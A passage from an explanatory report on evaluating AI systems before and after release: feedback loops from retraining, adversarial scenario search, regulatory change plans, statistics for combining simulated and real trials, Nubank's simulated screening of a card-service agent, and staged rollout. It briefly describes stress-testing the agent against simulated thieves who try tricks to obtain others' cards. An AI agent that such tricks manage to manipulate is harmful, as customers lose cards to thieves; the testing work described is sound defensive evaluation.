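and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the system does on one case Z. Ordinary tuning treats the data as fixed and changes only the θ inside the loss. Here, a new θ also changes the data.

Suppose a video app recommends clips of one length and works best when this equals the average length its users prefer, m. Seeing longer clips gives them a taste for longer clips, so that

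m = 10 + 0.5 × the current setting,

in minutes. Before release the app recommends nothing, which counts as a setting of 0, and users prefer 10 minutes. The developer therefore chooses 10, but after release the average moves to 15. Retuning to 15 moves it to 17.5, and retuning again moves it to 18.75. Each round halves the distance to 20, where the setting and the preference finally agree.

The number 0.5 is the response factor. If it were 1.2, the settings would run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on without settling, even though the data before release would look the same. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, if the loss is smooth and curved enough, retraining converges when the data respond weakly to the settings and can fail to converge when they respond strongly. With squared error, as in the clip example, the threshold is a response factor of 1.

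Repeated retraining can also cycle between the same settings. Suppose thieves stay away from the bank while its identity checks are strict. The recent data then contain hardly any theft, so retraining loosens the checks. The thieves return, and the next retraining tightens the checks again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that a developer who keeps retraining in this way always has a badly tuned model in service.

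Even when retraining converges, it may not reach the best setting. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). Retraining stops at a forecast of 75%, where the chance of heads is also 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly smaller average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). It overstates the chance of heads, but it also raises that chance to 77%, which makes the coin easier to predict. Retraining would never stay at 83%, since a forecast of 77% fits the resulting data better. The setting where retraining stops is close to the best one when the setting has only a weak effect on the data.

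*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a more recent result by Farina and Perdomo that offers a way out of the circles. However sharply the data respond to the model, a developer can find an approximately stable mixture of models, from which the system picks one at random for each use. Finding the mixture requires releasing several models, though, and each release can cost far more than collecting data. Stability also doesn't guarantee that the mixture is safe.

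### What the simulator has to include

A simulator of the clip app that contains only the users' tastes before release will recommend 10 minutes, however many users it simulates. It must also include the rule by which tastes respond to predict the move to 20, and the developer can't learn that rule from data collected under one setting. If the developer shows half the users 5-minute clips and the other half 15-minute clips, their average tastes will move to 12.5 and 17.5 minutes. Dividing this 5-minute difference by the 10-minute difference in settings gives the response factor of 0.5. Two settings aren't enough to show whether the response levels off for longer clips, so extrapolating to 60 minutes would be a guess.

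The developer must also record the deployed model's predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) argues that these are needed to foresee a new model's effect. Suppose a lender sets interest rates using predicted risk, but stores only each borrower's income and whether she defaulted. It can't tell how much of the risk came from her finances and how much from the rate it charged.

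For the card agent, the simulator would need thieves who choose which bank to attack and pass on what works. Random assignment is less helpful because a thief who learns a trick from one version can tell people who face the other. The bank could assign whole regions to each version instead, though thieves talk across regions too. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but a trick may take months to spread, so a test that simulates one week could show no response.

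### Which changes undo earlier evidence?

The bank doesn't have to repeat every test after every change, provided that it kept separate results for each kind of customer.

| Change | What the earlier tests still show | What the bank needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves make up a larger share of customers | The failure rate for each kind of customer | Recalculate the overall rate with the new shares |
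| Thieves adopt a new trick | The failure rates for honest customers | Test the agent against the new trick |
| The bank replaces the language model or rewrites its instructions | How the old version behaved | Rerun all the scenarios |
| The agent gains a tool for changing addresses | How it behaved without the tool | Rerun the scenarios and write new ones for the tool |
| The agent starts keeping notes on past conversations | How it behaves with an empty memory | Test long sequences of customers |

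If only thieves cause wrongly sent cards and their share of customers doubles, the rate of these errors doubles too. The bank can calculate this without a new simulation, but if it had recorded only the overall average, it would have to run the simulation again.

Replacing a system's language model can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. The old test scenarios remain useful, but their results don't carry over to the new model. Memory is a harder problem because the agent changes slightly as it stores new information after passing the test.

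Evidence goes out of date at different rates. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day but could not measure any benefit over versions last trained between February and May 2019, which were up to 11 months out of date. Rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, by contrast, often changed more from week to week than from one model to the next. A developer should therefore measure how fast conditions are changing before deciding how often to retest.

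### Tests that change with the system

A fixed set of scenarios becomes less informative as a system learns to pass it. Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020), in *The scenario coevolution paradigm*, propose developing the system and its tests in parallel, as opponents. They illustrate this with a simulated factory on a grid, where a learning agent has to get items fully processed despite obstacles:

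1. Generate a set of factory layouts at random, each with its obstacles in different places.
2. Train the agent on these layouts.
3. Use an evolutionary search to find layouts on which the current agent does badly.
4. Train the agent on the harder layouts and repeat.

Gabor and colleagues compared this agent with one that trained only on random layouts. They tested both on 1,000 random layouts at intervals over 10,000 rounds of training. The agent that faced evolving tests did better, even after they counted the computing time spent on the search, so the harder tests had improved its performance on ordinary layouts, at least in this small world.

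They formally define adaptation as improvement, so each new version must meet every goal that the last one met. Real learning doesn't guarantee this, which is a good reason to follow their advice to keep old scenarios when adding new ones. If a new version of the card agent handles a clever thief but can no longer replace a card for a customer abroad, only an old scenario will reveal the problem.

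Gabor and colleagues recommend that the data for the final test overlap as little as possible with the evolving set, though they admit that this duplicates a lot of work and that independent data are usually scarce. The search also can't find a trick that its simulator can't represent, so people still have to add new kinds of failure from real use by hand.

One proposal for systems that go on learning after release is a "cool-down". The system is allowed to change a great deal in the laboratory, less while engineers install it for a customer, and less again in everyday use. If it seems to need a drastic change after that, a person should review the change first. This limits how far the system can drift from the version that passed the test, but it slows the response to sudden changes, such as a new type of fraud.

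### Changes agreed in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes in advance by including a plan for them in its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says that the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

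Other changes may still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The final guidance dates from 18 August 2025 and is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

A plan for software that detects irregular heartbeats might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on recordings from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to detect at least as many cases as the old one in every age group, on recordings not used in training. It would not cover using the software to diagnose a different disease. The bank could voluntarily set similar rules, allowing its engineers to reword the agent's messages after a set of tests but requiring a full review before the agent is allowed to change addresses.

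Agreeing the tests beforehand stops anyone from relaxing them later, but repeated attempts can weaken even a fixed test. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer tries ten such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh data for each. It also has to name the changes to the system in advance, which is difficult when the system learns from every user and its developers don't know what it will learn.

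### Should a system learn from live users?

The main objection to training on live users is that they suffer from the system's mistakes while it learns. They can also teach it the wrong things, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot. Learning by trial and error is especially demanding because the system has to try different actions and detect which work better. On Puffer, where the differences are small and the results noisy, that would take an enormous amount of viewing. Yan and colleagues also concede that they can't rule out Fugu suddenly failing when someone connects from an unfamiliar kind of network.

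Fugu's design partly addresses the risk of training on real users. Its neural network learns from records of downloads under any of the controllers, so it doesn't need to make risky choices to learn. The network only makes predictions, which the system can check within seconds, and the planner that acts on them doesn't learn. Avoiding live training doesn't protect users from experiments either, since the copy of Fugu trained in an emulator gave real viewers the worst service of all. CausalSim reduces users' exposure further, because its developers could use data from one randomised trial to reject most of their candidates in simulation.

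This is a convincing case for video streaming, where mistakes do little harm. In half an hour of viewing, MPC-HM and Fugu differed by less than two seconds of stalling. The bank could copy the safer part of the design by training a model on past requests to predict which are fraudulent, while fixed rules decide when to check a customer's identity. It would be much harder to justify letting the agent skip checks to see what happens, because the bank may not hear about a stolen card until the customer reads her next statement, whereas a late chunk of video is noticed within seconds.

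## How are simulated and real trials combined to decide on a release?

Developers can run thousands of simulated trials but often only a few dozen real ones. If they run some scenarios in both settings, they can measure how far off the simulator is on average and correct its result. This correction works even if the simulator is badly biased. However, the simulator reduces the number of real trials needed only if its results predict which scenarios are harder in reality.

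### Correcting the simulated average

Let f be 1 if the system passes a scenario in simulation and 0 if it fails, and let Y be the same for reality. Since Y = f + (Y − f), the real success rate equals the simulated success rate plus the average difference between the two. The developer can estimate the first part from many cheap simulated runs and the second from a few *paired trials*, which run the same scenario in both settings. With N simulated runs and n paired trials,

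estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for researchers who have a few expensive measurements and many predictions from a program. Astronomers, for example, might classify some galaxies by eye and use software to classify the rest. The method requires no assumptions about how accurate the predictions are.

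Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object. Engineers then choose 50 scenarios at random and set them up for the real robot.

| | Real robot succeeds | Real robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot succeeds | 31 | 8 |
| Simulated robot fails | 2 | 9 |

The real robot succeeds 33 times (66%) and the simulated one 39 times (78%). The average difference is −12 percentage points, so the estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

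The difference is 0 in 40 trials, −1 in eight and +1 in two, so its variance is 10/50 − 0.12², or 0.186. The variance of the simulated results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

√(0.186/50 + 0.16/10,000) = 0.061,

or 6.1 points. The 50 real trials alone would give 6.7 points, and the engineers would need about 60 of them to get down to 6.1. The simulator has saved them ten real trials. Another million simulated runs would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the 50 pairs.

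### Why a simulator can add nothing

The same estimate can be written as the real success rate plus an adjustment:

66% + λ × (80% − 78%), with λ = 1.

The simulated robot did slightly worse on the 50 chosen scenarios than on all 10,000, which suggests the 50 were a little harder than usual. The adjustment raises the real result to compensate. With a weight λ below 1, the engineers rely on the simulator less. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the real trials alone.

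The best weight, when simulated runs are plentiful, is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. Here that is 0.105/0.172, or about 0.61. The estimate becomes 67.2% with a standard error of 5.7 points, which is as good as 70 real trials. In general, n paired trials are then worth

n/(1 − ρ²)

real trials, where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results of individual scenarios. In the example ρ is 0.54. At 0.9, the 50 pairs would be worth about 263 real trials.

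At zero correlation, they are worth 50, and the best weight is also zero. An uncorrelated simulator may have the right average, but its results on the chosen scenarios don't show whether those scenarios were hard for the real robot. Giving it full weight would only add noise, raising the standard error in the example to 8.9 points. A simulator that passes everything is equally useless here, as SimuHome was when it passed all 240 light commands. World models' high correlations with reality don't establish that they would help either, because most concern policies' average scores rather than results on individual scenarios.

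### SureSim

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Their version, SureSim, gives the simulator full weight. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated runs, they used models from an existing library. They scored each trial from 0 for failing to grasp the object to 1 for completing the task.

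The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. They tested 60 objects in both real and simulated trials, and up to 700 more in simulation only. The real and simulated scores for the 60 objects had a correlation of 0.72. SureSim's 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone, and it reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

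The researchers then left out one of the second policy's four starting positions, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. Among the other three, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than the real trials alone. Apparently the simulator reproduced the difficulty of the excluded position but not the smaller differences between easy cases. Developers should check the correlation on a few pairs before they build a large set of simulations, and check it again if they change the mix of scenarios.

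The savings are modest given how much work went into matching the two settings. Badithela and colleagues scanned the real background, calibrated the cameras and averaged each simulated result over many slightly different starting positions. Their statistical guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same mix as the real ones. They removed library objects with no counterpart among the real ones, but had to assume that the rest were similar enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *MetaFine*, a testing framework that also uses a few paired trials to correct simulated results, for robot tasks that need more precision.

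If engineers pair only scenarios that are easy to set up, the correction will reflect the simulator's error only in those scenarios. The simple formula can also understate the correction's uncertainty. If all 50 pairs agree, every difference is zero and so is the standard error, even though, by the rule of three, the simulator and reality could still disagree in up to 6% of scenarios at 95% confidence. SureSim uses confidence intervals that remain valid with few trials.

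### Stopping when the answer is clear

Developers want to stop real trials as soon as they know enough. But if they check an ordinary statistical test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, they are more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, corrects for repeated checking and can use simulated results as a starting point.

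Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe a way to estimate a system's average performance that allows developers to stop at any time. It works like a series of bets. For each possible success rate m₀, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that m₀ is wrong. After each real trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + b(Y − m₀),

where b is the size and direction of the bet, fixed before the trial. If m₀ is the true rate, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 5%. The 95% confidence interval contains every m₀ whose gambler has less than 20 dollars, and it remains valid however often the developer looks.

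The developer uses the simulator to choose the bets. When the simulator predicts a success rate of 80%, the gambler who bets against a rate of 50% sets b at 1.2, so each success multiplies the money by 1.6 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. If the prediction is right, this gambler will typically pass 20 dollars after about 16 trials, and the developer can then rule out a rate of 50%.

If the true rate is 50%, the same bet multiplies the money by 1.6 half the time and by 0.4 the other half, which averages 1. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't make a false conclusion more likely, but it can mean the developer needs more trials. If a simulator predicts 20% when the truth is 80%, the gambler bets in the wrong direction and loses, so the interval stays wide. Chen and Weng use several simulators and shift weight towards those that predict the real results best. They have tried the method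 only on synthetic examples, and it assumes that the trials are independent and the system doesn't change.

### How Nubank screened its card agent

A robot can try to pick up the same cup in both settings, but a bank can't ask a real customer to lose her card again. Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with about 140 million customers, instead used simulation to decide which versions of its card agent to try on real customers. Like the imaginary bank's agent, Nubank's can reissue cards and change the delivery address. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe the procedure:

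1. Write down what a change should improve, how to measure it and what result would be good enough.
2. Run the current agent on simulated customers and keep the conversations as a baseline.
3. Run the changed agent with the same simulator settings.
4. Score both sets of conversations with the same graders.
5. If the changed agent meets the standard, make it eligible for a live trial. Otherwise revise it and compare it with the same baseline again.

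A program called Snowglobe simulated the customers and generated the replies from the bank's tools. Before relying on it, the researchers ran four checks on four earlier versions of the agent that had served customers. For each version, they had 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones.

The first check compared length, and Snowglobe's simulated conversations were much too long. Real customers typed a median of 19 words per conversation, compared with 111 for simulated customers. They sent a median of three messages, compared with six in simulation.

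For the second check, the researchers represented the content of each conversation as a list of numbers. On average, the simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than real conversations about other subjects were. This test is easy to pass, and a simpler simulator, made of two language models with written instructions, also passed it.

The third check is the most relevant to choosing a version. A language model graded every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent failed to reissue a card properly. The table shows the average failure rate.

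| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last. The correlation with the real scores was 0.74 for Snowglobe and −0.09 for the simpler simulator.

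Four versions are too few to establish the high correlation of 0.74 that Alcobaça and colleagues report. Unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.99. The researchers had also set up the simulators using other conversations with the same four versions, so the check doesn't show how Snowglobe would rank a very different agent.

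In the fourth check, seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without knowing which were which. They correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones. Guessing would have given about 50% for both, so the simulated customers were often recognisable.

Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the others work for Nubank. This matters most for the comparison with the simpler simulator, which the researchers built themselves. The live results are harder to influence because they come from customers.

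### The live trials

Nubank first used the procedure to develop a new agent that handles a wider range of card problems. The researchers compared five versions by how often each passed a customer to a human unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations, the next three in 28.8% to 34%, and the fifth in 16%.

In a live trial against the old card agent, the new agent raised the *self-service rate*, the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a human, by 4.9 percentage points. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't, rose by 36.7 points. These are large gains, but the live trial didn't test the simulator's prediction. In simulation, the fifth version of the new agent had beaten the first, whereas the live trial compared the fifth version with the old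 agent, which could do less.

Nubank then looked for a replacement for GPT-5.2, the language model inside the new agent. The researchers tested 29 configurations of models with downloadable weights in over 16,000 simulated conversations, varying the model, how long it reasoned and the precision of its numbers. No configuration was best at everything, and they chose Qwen3.5-122B with reasoning switched on. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.2 failed in simulation.

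| What the grader checked | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the right information from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Looking up the required information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

Qwen's failure rate for looking up information was almost 15 times as high, so the researchers improved its instructions before the live trial. With real customers, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 points (95% confidence interval 7.95 to 9.69), and the 95th-percentile response time fell by a quarter. Satisfaction fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance, but the confidence interval includes a fall of up to four points.

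This is good evidence that a rough simulator can help a company find better agents, but much weaker evidence about how often the simulator is right. Nubank gave real customers only the versions that had passed the screen, so nobody knows whether any rejected version would have done better. The version in the last live trial also had better instructions than the one the researchers had scored against the other configurations. Nubank could measure the screen's mistakes by also running small live trials of a few rejected but harmless versions.

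Neither live measure counts cards sent to the wrong person, so a thief who gets a card without speaking to a human would raise the self-service rate.

Screening was also fast. The old agent went through ten versions in 212 days and the new one through five in 22 days, 4.8 times as fast per version. Some of the speedup may come from experience with the first agent or from better models. The simulator also caught failed tool calls before they could affect customers. But it was not connected to the bank's real card software, so it could not reveal delays, faulty records or duplicate orders.

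### What authorities ask before simulated results count

Live tests cannot cover everything, so the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams to explore thousands of cases in simulation, then check in the real world that the system behaves the same way in extreme ones. For the most faithful simulations, it recommends running the system's actual software in real time, because any substitute may hide important failures.

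The guidebook also says testers should validate the simulator, which it describes as hard because the simulation may lack a feature of the real environment that seems irrelevant to people but changes how a learned system behaves. Live data usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest, and no method can validate a simulator where live data are missing and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. The guidebook suggests combining live tests with a series of simulators of increasing fidelity, using each to check the simplifications in the one before. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the armed services had not yet published procedures for validating machine-learning models.

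Combining evidence from simulated and real trials is partly an organisational problem. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that contractors, development testers and operational testers work for different organisations, have different aims and test at different levels of realism. One group's results may therefore be hard for another to use.

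*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The regulation includes criteria for judging results from *virtual toolchains* (combinations of simulation programs) and requires manufacturers to report data once the vehicles are in use. The version in force dates from March 2026.

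Countries at the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, and their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The package includes a global technical regulation. According to a summary of the proposal for it in a database of vehicle rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026), manufacturers have to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, bring the evidence together in a safety case and monitor the vehicles after release.

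The other part, a regulation under which countries recognise one another's approvals, had not taken effect by early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless countries object within six months of the notice. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date.

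In two proposals from the negotiations, officials sought to limit the use of simulated evidence. An amendment of June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's purpose and limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in an explanation of the draft regulation that the European Commission proposed in April, assessors may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims but are expected to stay within the toolchain's capabilities.

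A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. Officials are now discussing virtual tests for other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a May workshop where most participants wanted to build on the new rules for automated driving. They still had to agree on levels of credibility, safety margins and how to treat uncertainty.

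### From simulation to full release

A bank that wants to release a new card agent can move it through four stages, each with more real parts than the last. It should set the conditions before it sees any results.

| Stage | What moves the agent forward | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | It meets the standard on scenarios that the bank didn't use for tuning | A search finds a plausible way to get someone else's card |
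| Emulation | It passes again with a copy of the real card software, including timeouts | It orders two cards or leaves a lost card active |
| Limited live trial | Staff approve every card, and overrule the agent no more often than the simulation predicted | Staff catch a serious error or a trick that the scenarios didn't include |
| Staged release | The failure rate stays within the limit as the agent serves more customers | Failures are too frequent for an agent that meets the limit |

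In the limited live trial, the agent talks to real customers, but a member of staff checks each card before it goes out. This lets the bank count the agent's wrong decisions without sending many cards to thieves. Staff make mistakes too, especially if the agent is nearly always right, so the bank should have a second person check some of the approvals.

In a staged release, the agent then acts alone for a growing share of customers. Suppose the bank receives 300,000 card requests a month and spends a month at each step.

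| Share of requests | Requests in the month | Failure rate that a clean month rules out | Chance of any failure if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 100% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

A month at 1% is far too short to show that the agent meets the bank's limit of 1 wrongly sent card in 100,000. But if the agent fails once in 1,000 requests, the bank will probably find out after about three wrongly sent cards. A full release would have sent about 300 in the same month. At each further step, the bank can detect failures ten times as rare.

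A single failure is stronger evidence against the agent in the first month than in the third. An agent that meets the limit would be unlikely to cause a failure in the first month, so if one occurs, the bank should withdraw the agent and investigate. In the third month, even an agent that exactly meets the limit will usually cause at least one. The bank should still find out how each failure happened, because a trick that worked once may spread.

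The bank also has to wait for customers' next statements before it counts a month as clean. If it wants to check the results every day, it needs a method that allows for repeated checks. It should keep the old agent ready throughout so it can switch back within minutes.

After a live failure, engineers should recreate the conversation in the simulator. If the agent fails there too, the simulator can represent the problem but the scenarios didn't include it, so the engineers can add it and resume the search. If the agent passes, the simulator has a fault, and every earlier pass that depended on the faulty part is in doubt. For instance, if the simulated thief gave up too early, the engineers would have to correct his behaviour and rerun all the scenarios with thieves, but they could keep the results on how quickly the agent serves honest customers.
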